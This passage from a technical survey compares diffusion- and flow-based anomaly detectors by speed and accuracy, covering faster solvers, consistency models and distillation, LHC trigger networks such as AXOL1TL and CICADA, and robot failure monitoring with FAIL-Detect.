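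That can't fully explain the equal times. DiffPath took 29 milliseconds per pass and LMD, which also has long sequential chains, took 19, so differences between networks and programs also matter. The pass count for a given method can also vary. Rouzoumka and colleagues list 300 passes for EigenScore instead of 7,000.

A camera that records 30 frames per second leaves 33 milliseconds to check each frame. GEPC, the fastest detector in the table, takes four and a half times as long. DUO takes more than eight times as long, so a single processor could check about one frame in nine, and each result would arrive more than eight frames late.

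CFS needs only one pass, but its published times are for batches, and the paper gives no latency for a single image. Rouzoumka and colleagues report 3.2 milliseconds per image with the older network and 5.9 with the newer one, on a laptop graphics processor that handled 128 images together, so a whole batch took 0.4 to 0.75 seconds. The mostly sequential detectors take 10 to 30 milliseconds per pass on the A100, which suggests that one CFS pass might fit within a frame, but that estimate is based on different networks.

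The laptop measurements also confirm that parallel passes lose their speed advantage on a busy processor. MSMA makes ten passes in parallel and DiffPath makes ten in sequence, but with the older network they took 19.5 and 19.7 milliseconds per image. At about 2 milliseconds per pass, DUO's 197 passes would take nearly 0.4 seconds per image, about 120 times as long as CFS.

### Why the rankings differ between papers

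The same detectors rank differently depending on who tests them. The table shows average AUROCs from three comparisons. Barkley and colleagues took their figures for other detectors from the DiffPath paper. The last column uses the newer of the two networks.

| Detector | Javid and colleagues | Barkley and colleagues | Rouzoumka and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM-OOD | 0.817 | 0.742 | 0.559 |
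| LMD | 0.771 | 0.868 | not tested |
| MSMA | not tested | 0.928 | 0.796 |
| DiffPath | 0.784 | 0.918 | 0.792 |
| GEPC | 0.784 | not tested | 0.774 |
| SCOPED | 0.756 | 0.892 | not tested |
| EigenScore | 0.838 | not tested | not tested |
| DUO | 0.897 | not tested | not tested |
| CFS | not tested | not tested | 0.916 |

Some of the variation comes from the choice of dataset pairs. Javid and colleagues include three difficult pairs, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, that the other two comparisons lack. Without those pairs, their average for SCOPED would be 0.803, still well below the 0.892 in the SCOPED paper. For DiffPath, most of the remaining difference comes from one pair. With SVHN as the familiar data and CelebA as the foreign data, DiffPath scores 0.328 in one comparison and 0.979 in another, although both used a diffusion model trained on CelebA.

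A detector could separate two datasets by their difference in blur, so Barkley and colleagues shrink the sharper dataset to the resolution of the other before enlarging both.

Results also vary with the diffusion model used, so Rouzoumka and colleagues give every detector the same one, along with the same images and matched noise levels, and count the passes each detector uses. In their main test, the shared model was trained on CIFAR-10, even when SVHN or CelebA served as the familiar data. In those cases, "familiar" means similar to a reference set, and the diffusion model is used only for measurements.

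This puts DDPM-OOD at a disadvantage because the method assumes that the model has learned to restore only familiar images. With CelebA as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the foreign data, its AUROC was 0.441 to 0.476 when the shared model was trained on CIFAR-10, and 0.750 to 0.841 when the model was trained on CelebA.

But the shared model can't explain all of DDPM-OOD's poor results. When CIFAR-10 is the familiar data, the model was trained on exactly that data, yet the AUROC against SVHN is still only 0.124 to 0.132. The distance measure is probably the cause. Rouzoumka and colleagues use squared error alone, whereas the original detector adds LPIPS, which corrected the ranking on this pair in tests by Graham and colleagues. Judging the original method by the shared-model results alone would therefore badly underestimate it.

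Neither of the two 2026 comparisons includes both DUO and CFS, but their results can be roughly compared when CIFAR-10 is the familiar data, because both detectors then use an EDM network trained on CIFAR-10. DUO's AUROCs were 0.986 against SVHN, 0.872 against CelebA and 0.876 against CIFAR-100, while the two-layer CFS scored 0.969, 0.468 and 0.665. The test images differ, but the large gaps on CelebA and CIFAR-100 suggest that DUO's extra passes improve detection on these harder pairs.

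### The pairs that stay hard

In the comparison by Javid and colleagues, EigenScore reached an AUROC of 0.880 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 and DUO reached 0.876, while the other detectors were close to guessing. With 500 images from each dataset, the sampling error is about 0.01, so the two are tied. Both did much worse with the datasets swapped. CFS had an FPR95 of about 86% on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 with either network, which makes it almost useless as a filter for such images.

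CelebA is unexpectedly hard to detect as foreign when the familiar data are CIFAR images. DUO had an AUROC of 0.544 with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, and the two-layer CFS had 0.468 to 0.524 with CIFAR-10. CFS rose to between 0.907 and 0.957 when the shared model was trained on CelebA instead, but that model had already learned from the dataset the detector was supposed to identify as foreign. An operator who doesn't know what foreign data will arrive can't count on this advantage, which also inflates other results that rely on a CelebA model, including some of DiffPath's.

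Detection does not always get harder as images get larger. On human faces at 256 by 256 pixels against animal faces, DUO had an AUROC of 0.999, compared with 0.818 for GEPC and 0.532 for EigenScore. Javid and colleagues used 8 directions instead of 32 because of memory limits, and they give no timing at this size.

These scores work less well when the familiar data are more varied. Rouzoumka and colleagues tested CFS on 200 ImageNet classes with a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. The version with one decoder layer had an AUROC of 0.909 against textures, but only 0.655 and 0.536 against the near-OOD collections NINCO and SSB-hard. MSMA and DiffPath did worse on all three, despite using ten times as many passes.

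## Reducing the number of sampling steps

Detectors that restore an input with a diffusion model spend most of their time in chains of denoising steps. Each step starts from the previous step's output, so the steps of a chain can't run in parallel. LMD runs ten chains of 1,000 steps per image, which took 191 seconds. With 25 steps per chain and the same time per step, it would take about 4.8 seconds.

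Better solvers reduce sampling to about 10 to 50 steps without retraining the network. Consistency models and distilled samplers reduce it to one or two steps but require training a new network. Some detectors don't generate a complete sample and instead run the network on noisy copies of the input, in passes that don't depend on one another.

### Solvers that take larger steps

The original diffusion sampler removes a little noise at each step and then adds a smaller amount of new noise. Its formula is accurate only when neighbouring noise levels are close, so it commonly uses 1,000 steps.

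DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit models) adds no fresh noise. It takes the network's estimates of the clean image, $D$, and of the noise, $\hat\varepsilon_t$, and mixes them in the proportions of a lower noise level $s$:

$$x_s=\alpha_s D(x_t,t)+\beta_s\hat\varepsilon_t.$$

Level $s$ can lie far below level $t$, so DDIM can skip most of the levels without any retraining.

DPM-Solver++ makes each large step more accurate. With $\ell=\log(\alpha/\beta)$, which rises as the noise falls, the exact path from level $t$ to level $s$ is

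$$x_s=\frac{\beta_s}{\beta_t}x_t+\beta_s\int_{\ell_t}^{\ell_s}e^{\ell}D(x_\ell,\ell)\,d\ell.$$

The only unknown is how $D$ changes during the step. If $D$ stays constant, the formula reduces to DDIM. DPM-Solver++ instead extrapolates from the estimates saved at earlier steps, which takes no extra passes. In its second-order version, halving the step size cuts the error to about a quarter, compared with half for DDIM.

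A one-dimensional example shows the error caused by steps that are too large. Suppose the familiar data are single numbers with mean 0 and variance 4, and the denoiser is ideal. Generated samples should then have a standard deviation of 2. The table describes the samples DDIM produces from pure noise when the noise levels are evenly spaced in the angle $\theta$, where $\alpha=\sin\theta$ and $\beta=\cos\theta$. The last column is the average squared distance between a sample and an unrelated familiar value.

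| DDIM steps | Standard deviation of samples | Average squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 4.64 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 5.78 |
| 10 | 1.71 | 6.93 |
| Exact path | 2.00 | 8.00 |

In one step, DDIM always returns the average of the data. With more steps, the outputs regain their variety and the distances grow. The average distance to an OOD value changes by the same amount, so a detector that used these distances as OOD scores would need a different threshold for each number of steps. With four steps, a threshold set for the exact path would let too many OOD values through.

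### What a faster solver did to the threshold

*NV-Tesseract-AD* (Gautam, Ravikiran and colleagues, 2026) reports such a shift in an Nvidia detector for sensor readings. The detector hides half of the readings in a window of 100 time steps and uses a diffusion model to restore them from the other half. The OOD score is the average absolute difference between the real and restored readings. The detector takes the median of eight restorations to reduce random variation.

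Replacing the original 1,000-step sampler with 25 steps of DPM-Solver++ cut the time per window from about 500 milliseconds to about 12. The table gives both samplers' F1 scores on three datasets that the model had not trained on, using either an automatically chosen threshold or the best possible threshold, which requires the true labels.

| Dataset | Sampler | Run time (seconds) | F1, automatic threshold | F1, best threshold |
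|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling people | 1,000 steps | 562 | 0.069 | 0.104 |
| | 25 steps, one process | 99 | 0.084 | 0.118 |
| | 25 steps, several processes | 270 | 0.048 | 0.110 |
| Network traffic | 1,000 steps | 325 | 0.070 | 0.182 |
| | 25 steps, one process | 77 | 0.095 | 0.191 |
| | 25 steps, several processes | 131 | 0.096 | 0.196 |
| Wafer manufacturing | 1,000 steps | 380 | 0.109 | 0.167 |
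| | 25 steps, one process | 94 | 0.117 | 0.217 |
| | 25 steps, several processes | 135 | 0.092 | 0.180 |

Gautam and colleagues report a speedup of 3.5 to 5.7 times, while the individual timings give 4.0 to 5.7 times with one process and 2.1 to 2.8 times with several. These speedups are far below the fortyfold cut in steps because reading data and other work take as long as before. Assuming that sampling became 40 times faster and nothing else changed, about 87 of the remaining 94 seconds on the wafer data go to other work, so an even faster sampler would hardly help there.

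The best possible F1 never fell with the faster solver, so the OOD scores still separated normal from abnormal readings about as well. The F1 with an automatic threshold rose in four cases and fell in two. Gautam and colleagues conclude that the solver is part of the detector and that anyone who changes the solver must validate the detector again.

The solver can't explain all of the variation, though. The single-process and multi-process runs used the same solver, but their F1 scores on the falling data were 0.084 and 0.048. Different random noise may account for some of this gap. Every F1 in the table is also low, so a small change in the threshold can cause a large relative change in F1.

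Resetting the threshold after changing the solver requires only rescoring the held-out in-distribution inputs. This corrects for a shift that affects all scores equally, but not for a change in how the scores rank the inputs. Checking the ranking requires testing on known out-of-distribution inputs.

### Consistency models

A solver still has to follow the path from noise to data. A consistency model, which Yang Song and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns to predict where the path ends. Its defining property is that every point on one path gives the same output:

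$$f(x_t,t)=f(x_s,s),\qquad f(x_{t_{\min}},t_{\min})=x_{t_{\min}}.$$

Here $x_t$ and $x_s$ are any two points on the same path, and $t_{\min}$ is the lowest noise level. The second condition rules out a network that gives the same answer to everything. The design of the network enforces it:

$$f(x,t)=c_{\text{skip}}(t)\,x+c_{\text{out}}(t)\,F(x,t),$$

with $c_{\text{skip}}=1$ and $c_{\text{out}}=0$ at $t_{\min}$. In the one-dimensional example above, the exact path from pure noise doubles the starting value, so a consistency model only has to learn to multiply by 2. One pass then gives samples with the right standard deviation, where one DDIM step gives zero.

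Training takes an input $x$ and one noise sample $\varepsilon$, and adds that noise at two neighbouring strengths, $t_n$ and $t_{n+1}$. The strength is the standard deviation of the noise, and the input itself does not shrink. The loss penalises any difference between the two outputs:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{CT}}=\mathbb E\left[w(t_n)\,\bigl\|f_\theta(x+t_{n+1}\varepsilon,\,t_{n+1})-f_{\theta^-}(x+t_n\varepsilon,\,t_n)\bigr\|^2\right].$$

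The weights $\theta^-$ are a slowly moving average of the current weights $\theta$, and $w$ balances the noise levels. At the lowest noise level, the output must equal the input. At each higher level, up to pure noise, the output must agree with the output at the level below. Another version, consistency distillation, gets the less noisy point by taking one solver step with a trained diffusion model as the teacher.

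This loss does not require the model to remove defects, and the second condition makes the model return a lightly noised input almost unchanged, including any defect. A detector therefore has to add enough noise to hide the defect or learn from examples how to repair defects.

### CM3D-AD on small computers

Pranav A, Shashank B and colleagues (2026), in *Two Steps Are All You Need*, chose to train on examples. Their detector, CM3D-AD, looks for defects in point clouds, which describe an object's surface as thousands of positions in space. During training it adds artificial bumps and dents to good objects, and then noise. A second network summarises the object's overall shape to guide the restoration. The loss adds two terms to the consistency loss, which compare both outputs with the undamaged object:

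$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{CT}}+\|f_\theta-x_{\text{clean}}\|^2+\|f_{\theta^-}-x_{\text{clean}}\|^2.$$

With both terms, the average AUROC on Anomaly-ShapeNet, a set of 40 kinds of synthetic objects, was 0.762. Removing one term lowered it to 0.725 or 0.689, depending on which was removed. Pranav A and colleagues give no result for the consistency loss alone, so their experiments don't show how well an ordinary consistency model would remove defects.

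They compared CM3D-AD with R3D-AD, an earlier detector that restores point clouds with a diffusion model, on two small computers.

| | CM3D-AD | R3D-AD |
|---|---|---|
| Time on a Raspberry Pi 4 | 6.3 s | 424.5 s |
| Time on a Jetson Nano | 1.9 s | 101.3 s |
| Memory on a Raspberry Pi 4 | 306 MB | 488 MB |
| Arithmetic operations | 1.7 billion | 135 billion |
| AUROC, Anomaly-ShapeNet | 0.762 | 0.749 |
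| AUROC, Real3D-AD (scans of real objects) | 0.728 | 0.734 |

The paper claims a speed-up of up to 80 times. The number of arithmetic operations fell by a factor of 78, but the measured times fell by factors of 67 on the Raspberry Pi and 53 on the Jetson Nano. Even an 80-fold speed-up would leave more than five seconds per object on the Raspberry Pi. The inspection line for plastic vials, described earlier, allows 500 milliseconds between strips, about a quarter of the time CM3D-AD takes on the faster of these two computers.

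The AUROCs come from two sampling steps. After the first step, the model adds some noise to its output and restores it again. Pranav A and colleagues found that the second step made reconstructions much better and that further steps added little. But they measured this by Chamfer distance, which averages the distance from each point in one cloud to the nearest point in the other, and they report no AUROC for a single step. They also say the timings are for single-step inference. The AUROCs and timings may therefore come from different settings, and two-step inference could take longer than 6.3 seconds.

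### Distilled samplers

Distillation trains a student network to produce in one pass what a teacher diffusion model produces in many. A student trained only to minimise the squared difference from the teacher's outputs tends to produce blurred results if those outputs vary at random. Adversarial distillation therefore adds a discriminator, as in a GAN, which pushes the student towards sharp and realistic outputs.

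OmiAD (Yaoxuan Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses adversarial distillation to turn a masked diffusion model into a one-step detector of industrial defects. *Flow Mismatching* (Chen, Moradi and colleagues, 2026) reports that OmiAD processes 39 images per second. It also lists the masked diffusion model with an AUROC of 0.984 on MVTec-AD, a standard set of 15 kinds of products and materials, and 0.948 on VisA, a similar set. These figures do not separate the original model from the distilled one, so they can't show how much accuracy was lost in distillation.

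There are reasons to expect distillation to reduce detection accuracy somewhat. The student learns to match the teacher on in-distribution inputs, so training does little to constrain its behaviour on out-of-distribution ones. It could match every in-distribution restoration and still fail to remove a scratch from a defective image. The discriminator doesn't prevent this, because it is trained to assess whether an output looks real, not whether the student removed a particular defect. The student can also suffer from mode dropping, as GANs do, and may then fail to restore a rare but normal part.

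Projection Regret comes closest to testing this worry. It did slightly better with a one-pass consistency model than with an ordinary diffusion model. This result may not apply to detectors that rely on a single restoration, because Projection Regret compares two and so depends less on either being perfect.

### Flow matching in one evaluation

Flow matching normally generates a sample by following velocities through many small steps. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching*, reduced it to a single evaluation for tables of numbers, such as census records. In their method, TCCM (time-conditioned contraction matching), every familiar record $z$ should move towards the origin. The correct velocity is therefore always $-z$, and training minimises

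$$\mathbb E\,\|f_\theta(z,t)+z\|,$$

where $t$ is a random time between 0 and 1. The OOD score is the same quantity for a new record at one fixed time:

$$\text{OOD score}(z)=\|f_\theta(z,1)+z\|.$$

TCCM can't generate data because it moves every input to the same point. Its OOD score is a reconstruction error, with the negated network output $-f_\theta(z,1)$ serving as the reconstruction of $z$. As with an autoencoder, a network that copied every record would satisfy the training objective perfectly. Li and colleagues prove that anomalies score higher on average when the data are mixtures of Gaussians, but the proof assumes that the learned velocity is wrong for anomalies, which is what needs to be shown.

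In practice, the method still had the best average rank by AUROC, at 5.7, across 47 datasets and 45 detectors. On the largest dataset, with 299,285 census records of 500 values each, it scored the test data in 1.5 seconds. The diffusion-based detector with the second-best average rank took 48,942 seconds, or more than 13 hours. These are different methods, so the ratio doesn't show how much time removing steps saves.

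TCCM performs much worse on images. Chen and colleagues adapted it to a U-Net and measured an AUROC of 0.639 on MVTec-AD. A likely reason is that a U-Net's skip connections carry fine detail straight from input to output, which makes it easy to copy the input.

### Comparing velocities without following them

Flow Mismatching, the detector that Chen and colleagues propose, keeps ordinary flow matching and changes only the test. It works as follows:

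1. Draw a noise image $x_0$ and mix it with the test image $y$ to get $x_t=(1-t)x_0+ty$. Here $t=1$ is the clean end.
2. Run the network once to get its velocity $v(x_t,t)$.
3. Compare that with $y-x_0$, the velocity that leads straight to the test image.
4. Repeat for ten noise images and ten values of $t$.
5. For each pixel and each $t$, keep the smallest squared difference among the ten noise images. Average these over $t$ with weight $t^2$.

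The network has learned velocities that lead to images of defect-free products, so on a scratch those velocities should differ from the direction towards the test image. Taking the smallest difference across the noise images removes false alarms caused by a single noise image. When the threshold was set to catch 95% of the defective images in MVTec-AD, the detector flagged 23.1% of the good ones if it averaged over the noise images, but 8.6% if it took the minimum.

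The velocity difference is a familiar quantity in another form. The network's estimate of the noise is $\hat x_0=x_t-t\,v(x_t,t)$, and substituting this gives

$$t^2\,\|v(x_t,t)-(y-x_0)\|^2=\|\hat x_0-x_0\|^2.$$

Flow Mismatching measures how badly the network estimates the noise, without completing the sampling process. Chen and colleagues split the average of this error into a denoising term and a mismatch term, much as Javid and colleagues did for reconstruction error. Out-of-distribution images that are easy to denoise could therefore still get lower OOD scores. This is probably less of a problem for detecting industrial defects, because images of a scratched bottle and an intact one are nearly the same.

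The default setting uses 100 passes that don't depend on one another, but it handles only 3.9 images per second on an A100 processor. The rate rises to 15.9 with 25 passes and 86.4 with four. The time per pass stays between 2.5 and 2.9 milliseconds, so running passes in parallel saved little time. Accuracy generally improved with more passes.

### Does detection need good samples?

Flow Mismatching also tests a version that finishes the restoration, which made detection slightly worse than only comparing velocities. Both versions use the same trained network and need 100 passes. The restoring version mixes the test image half and half with noise, follows the velocities for ten steps, and repeats this for ten noise images. Its AUROC on MVTec-AD was 0.966, compared with 0.987 for the version that only compares velocities. Its average precision for marking defective pixels was 0.612, compared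 with 0.675.

*FirstDiff* (Boudaghi, Nemati and Zare, 2026) provides similar evidence for time series. It adds noise to a window of 96 sensor readings and runs the denoiser once, at the highest of 100 noise levels. The OOD score at each time point is the Mahalanobis distance between the predicted noise and the average predicted noise for normal data.

One pass took 1.25 milliseconds per window on an RTX 4090, while all 100 steps took 99.7 milliseconds. The table gives F1 scores for the same network.

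| Dataset | One pass | Full reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| SMD (internet servers) | 0.815 | 0.905 |
| PSM (eBay servers) | 0.973 | 0.964 |
| MSL (Mars rover) | 0.930 | 0.884 |
| SWaT (water treatment) | 0.967 | 0.895 |
| SMAP (satellite) | 0.963 | 0.769 |
| Average | 0.929 | 0.883 |

One pass did better on four of the five datasets but clearly worse on SMD. Combining the full reconstruction with the one-pass distance raised the average F1 score to 0.935. Combining two distances from the same single pass gave 0.937, so the other 99 passes did not improve the average. Boudaghi and colleagues don't say how they chose the thresholds for these scores, which matters because the choice can favour one method over another.

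A pass at the highest noise level probably contains information about the input because the short schedule never reaches pure noise. The usual linear schedule adds noise with between 0.01% and 2% of the total variance at each step. After 1,000 steps, less than 0.01% of the variance still comes from the input. With the same limits, about 36% does after 100 steps. If Boudaghi and colleagues kept those limits, their "first step" is a pass at a medium noise level, much like the passes used to compute score norms in MSMA.

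Although its network pass is short, FirstDiff took an average of 26 readings to flag an anomaly after its onset in the eBay data, and 142 readings in the satellite data. If a sensor reports once a second, those delays are far longer than the 98 milliseconds the method saves.

AnoF-Diff uses single passes to stop a robot when something goes wrong. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AnoF-Diff*, trained a diffusion model on the forces and torques at a robot's wrist while it tightened nuts or pried planks apart. The model also receives the robot's position without noise, because the same force can be normal in one position and alarming in another. For each new window $f$, the detector makes $K$ copies with different noise levels $t_i$, denoises each by one step, and averages the errors:

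$$\text{OOD score}(f)=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\bigl\|f_{t_i-1}-D_1(f_{t_i})\bigr\|.$$

Here $f_{t_i-1}$ is the window with slightly less noise, and $D_1$ is one denoising step. The network processes all $K$ copies together. Lin and colleagues report that this method detected anomalies about as well as the full chain. They set the threshold using normal runs of the real robot, which suits a task where nobody can list every possible failure.

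These results suggest that a detector usually doesn't need a finished sample. The restoration doesn't have to be sharp and realistic everywhere, as long as its error is larger for out-of-distribution inputs than for normal ones. Extra steps can even obscure this difference, because every step after the first works on the model's own output, and added details that aren't in the input increase the error for normal inputs.

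Finished samples may still have an advantage when the problem lies in the overall arrangement of an image rather than in any one part. Flow Mismatching often marks only the edges of a large foreign object, because the interior looks normal up close. Chen and colleagues reproduced this with images that should be entirely black or entirely white. When the predictor had access to only 11 by 11 pixels at a time, it missed the whole interior of a white square on a black background. An ideal predictor with access to the full image marked all of it. More sampling steps alone would not necessarily fix this, because the error came from how little of the image the predictor could use at once.

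### Smaller representations and lower precision

A latent diffusion model also reduces the computation in each remaining step by working on a compressed version of the image. A common design turns a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels into a grid of 64 by 64 positions with four values each, which reduces 786,432 values to 16,384. The compression takes an extra encoder pass, and a detector that compares pixels also needs a decoder pass.

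That fixed computation matters more as the number of steps falls. Chen and colleagues built a version of Flow Mismatching that works on features from the DINOv2 encoder. The table compares it with the pixel version on an A100. The pixel version's operation counts are based on an assumed 25.3 billion operations per pass.

| Passes | Operations, pixels | Operations, features | Time, pixels | Time, features |
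|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 633 billion | 670 billion | 63 ms | 90 ms |
| 100 | 2,530 billion | 2,036 billion | 258 ms | 198 ms |

One pass on features takes 18.2 billion operations, fewer than a pass on pixels, but the encoder adds 215 billion per image. If both figures were counted the same way, using features reduces the total only when the detector makes more than about 30 passes. A one-step detector would therefore need fewer operations if it worked on pixels instead of using this encoder.

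Compression can change accuracy too. On MVTec-AD, the feature version had an AUROC of 0.973 with 25 passes, while the pixel version had 0.987 with 100 passes. The feature version did outline defects better by one measure. The two versions also compute the OOD score differently, so the use of features may not be the only cause of these differences.

Lowering numerical precision from 32 bits to 16 halves the memory that the weights occupy, and many processors do 16-bit arithmetic faster. Chen and colleagues ran their feature version in 16 bits but did not time it in 32, so their figures don't show how much the lower precision contributed to its speed.

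Rounding affects some OOD scores more than others. A reconstruction error averages over many pixels, so rounding errors largely cancel. EigenScore and DUO are more sensitive to rounding because they subtract two nearly equal outputs. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the next number above 1 is about 1.008. If a small shift of the input moves an output from 1.000 to 1.001, both values round to 1 and the measured difference is zero. Such a detector would need larger shifts, or 32-bit arithmetic where it computes the difference.

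## Detectors that run under fixed time limits

Some detectors must produce a result before a deadline set by the equipment around them. One at the Large Hadron Collider has 50 nanoseconds. A camera that records 30 frames per second allows 33 milliseconds per frame, and a robot that plans its movements several times a second allows a few hundred milliseconds per plan. The collider's detectors are in regular use to select which data physicists keep. The robot, video and sensor detectors in this section have been timed only in experiments, and some of those timings leave out work that a complete system would have to do.

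### Triggers at the Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) collides protons 40 million times per second. CMS, one of its large experiments, can store only about 1,000 of these collisions per second for detailed study. *Real-time Anomaly Detection at the L1 Trigger of CMS Experiment* (Gandrakota, 2024) describes the trigger, the system that selects them in two stages. The first stage, Level 1, runs on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can configure for a particular calculation. Level 1 has 4 microseconds to decide on each collision. It passes on about 100,000 per second, and the ones it rejects are permanently lost. The second stage runs on ordinary processors and makes the final selection.

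Most trigger rules select collisions with patterns that physicists already expect, such as a large total momentum in jets (narrow sprays of particles). A new particle that leaves a different pattern could go unnoticed. CMS has therefore added two OOD detectors, AXOL1TL and CICADA, which learn what ordinary collisions look like and select unusual ones.

AXOL1TL is a VAE. Its input is a short summary that Level 1 has already computed: up to ten jets, four electrons or photons, four muons, and the momentum that seems to be missing from the collision. With three numbers for most of these, the input has fewer than 60 values. The encoder turns them into a distribution over codes of eight values, with means $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_8$. Until 2025, the OOD score was

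$$\text{OOD score}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{8}\mu_i^2.$$

This is one part of the penalty that a VAE places on its codes during training. For a code distribution with standard deviations $\sigma_i$, the full penalty is

$$\mathrm{KL}=\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{8}\left(\mu_i^2+\sigma_i^2-1-\log\sigma_i^2\right).$$

The detector sums the squared means and drops the other terms, including the logarithms, which are awkward to compute on a chip. If all eight means are 0.5, the OOD score is 2. If one mean rises to 3, the score rises to 10.75. Common collisions dominate the average penalty, so training pulls their means towards zero most strongly. A rare collision can have means further from zero, but training does not guarantee this.

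The decoder is needed only for training. On the chip, the encoder runs once and the circuit adds up eight squares, all within 50 nanoseconds. Collisions arrive every 25 nanoseconds, so the circuit has to start on the next one before it has finished the last. To make the network small enough, CMS trains it with low-precision numbers from the start. A program called hls4ml then helps translate it into a circuit.

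CMS first tested AXOL1TL on a copy of the trigger hardware that received live data but did not affect what was stored. During 2024 data-taking, AXOL1TL ran with five thresholds. CMS stored a reduced form of the collisions that scored above the middle threshold, and those above the strictest went on to full analysis.

The anomaly scores tended to be higher for collisions that produced more particles. This probably helps find new physics that creates many jets, but an unusual collision with few particles could be missed. Image models have a similar weakness, since they often assign high likelihoods to simple images unlike those they were trained on.

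Giacalone reports that the 2025 version adds a feature extractor trained with VICReg, a method that keeps features informative without labels, and now uses the squared reconstruction error, $\sum_i(x_i-x_i')^2$, as its OOD score. At the same total rate, it detects a larger fraction of most simulated signals than the previous version did.

Computing a reconstruction error normally requires a decoder, and Giacalone doesn't explain how the chip obtains the error. Vami (2026), in *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment*, describes AXOL1TL as running only its encoder, but that description covers the 2024 data. The 2025 chip may therefore also run a decoder, or a network that predicts the error directly. Giacalone says that the full system meets Level 1's time limit.

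### Predicting the error without reconstructing

CICADA predicts the reconstruction error directly. It works earlier in the trigger than AXOL1TL, on a grid of 18 by 14 energy measurements from the calorimeter, the part of the experiment that measures particles' energy. Gerlach, Kauffman and Mallampalli (2025), in *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection*, explain how it works. An autoencoder with about 300,000 parameters learns to reconstruct ordinary collisions, but it is too large for the chip. A second network with about 10,000 parameters, the student, therefore learns to predict the autoencoder's error from the same grid. Its training target is

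$$Q=\text{quantize}\bigl(\log(32\cdot\text{error})\bigr),$$

where the logarithm compresses the range and the quantization rounds the result to fit the chip's number format. Only the student runs in the trigger, and it takes less than 200 nanoseconds.

Ordinary collisions all have small errors, so a student trained only on them would not learn to predict large errors. Gerlach and colleagues therefore added simulated collisions with known high errors. The student was still trained to predict the autoencoder's error rather than a label, but the choice of examples can affect which anomalies it scores accurately. In their experiments, the added examples and the test anomalies were both pairs of top quarks, but decayed in different ways. The results are therefore weaker evidence about other kinds of anomaly.

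The autoencoder's AUROC on these test anomalies was 0.81 for one type of decay and 0.85 for the other. Gerlach and colleagues designed smaller students. The existing design takes 16 clock cycles, or 100 nanoseconds, and uses about 159,000 of the chip's basic logic elements. A version that learns how many bits to use for each weight takes 50 nanoseconds and about 25,000 elements, with similar accuracy. A network built entirely from logic gates takes 19 nanoseconds, but it performed poorly on the top-quark collisions. These figures are estimates from design software, made before the final layout on a chip.

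ATLAS, the LHC's other large general-purpose experiment, has a trigger called GELATO. Its Level 1 model combines a VAE with a GAN, but only the encoder runs on the chip. The discriminator makes the reconstructions sharper during training, so it affects the encoder's weights but adds no time per collision. A simpler autoencoder in the second stage then checks the collisions the first model selected. According to Giacalone, GELATO currently selects one collision per second at Level 1 and one every ten seconds in the second stage. The targets are 500 and 10 per second, respectively.

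None of these triggers generates samples. The original AXOL1TL uses the means of the code distribution instead of sampling from it, CICADA's student outputs a score directly, and GELATO's Level 1 model leaves out its decoder. Diffusion models are far too slow for these limits. In the timings by Javid and colleagues, even detectors that ran their passes in parallel averaged 1.4 milliseconds per pass on an A100, which is 28,000 times AXOL1TL's limit of 50 nanoseconds. Diffusion networks are also much larger than the triggers' networks, but even ten small passes in sequence would be hard to fit within that limit.

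### What the triggers have found

AXOL1TL and CICADA selected more than four billion collisions in 2024, about as many as the LHC produces in 100 seconds. According to Vami, the collisions that no other trigger had selected took up less than 1% of the Level 1 rate.

Muon pairs in the data selected by AXOL1TL show clear peaks at the masses of two known particles, the J/psi and the Z boson. The Z boson, which is rarer and more energetic, stands out more than it would in unselected data. This shows that the trigger favours some rare processes, but Vami stresses that the analysis is not a search for new physics. That search is the next step, so nobody yet knows whether the four billion collisions contain anything new.

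CMS has completed a different search, using data recorded from 2016 to 2018, for new heavy particles that decay into two unusual jets. It used five anomaly-detection methods, each of which kept the most anomalous 1% of collisions. The largest deviation any of them found was 2.9 standard deviations, and physicists usually require five to claim a discovery. The methods were more sensitive than a search that ignored the structure of the jets, but less sensitive than one designed for a particular signal.

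This search did use generated samples. One method, CATHODE, trained a normalizing flow on ordinary collisions, used it to generate artificial collisions, and trained a classifier to distinguish these from the real data. This approach is practical when the data are already stored and the analysis has no deadline.

### Monitoring a robot with a flow

Many recent robots learn tasks by imitating human demonstrations. A diffusion or flow-matching model generates the next few movements from the camera images and the robot's joint positions. When something unexpected happens, the model still generates movements, which may be wrong. A monitor has to detect the problem early enough to stop the robot or call a person.

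Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, present FAIL-Detect, which learns only from successful runs. Its best OOD score, called logpZO, uses a second flow model trained on the robot's observations. The detector follows the flow from a new observation $O$ to the noise end, reaches a point $Z$, and computes

$$\text{OOD score}(O)=\|Z\|^2.$$

Familiar observations should end up as ordinary Gaussian noise, while unfamiliar ones may land further from the centre. Scoring observations by this distance amounts to calculating the likelihood without the spreading term, which is slow and hard to estimate. Leaving that term out also improved detection in some of the experiments on image features described earlier. The score fails for observations that land unusually close to the centre, which it rates as familiar even though Gaussian noise almost never falls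 there.

FAIL-Detect sets its threshold with conformal prediction, which uses successful runs to limit the rate of false alarms. In a simple version, the threshold is the highest OOD score seen in 19 successful runs. If a new successful run is of the same kind, its highest score is equally likely to have any rank among the 20 runs, so it exceeds the threshold at most 5% of the time. FAIL-Detect's own threshold changes during the task, and at each moment it equals the average score of successful runs at that point plus a margin.

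Xu and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks, such as placing a square on a peg, and on two tasks in which a real two-armed robot folded a towel or cleaned up a spill. To cause failures, they moved the camera midway through a simulated run, crumpled the towel, or replaced it with one of a new colour.

Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs not flagged, was about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. Guessing gives 50%. These figures use the best-performing OOD score in each test, so they overstate what an operator could expect from one score chosen in advance. The logpZO score was among the top three in 11 of 16 simulated comparisons.

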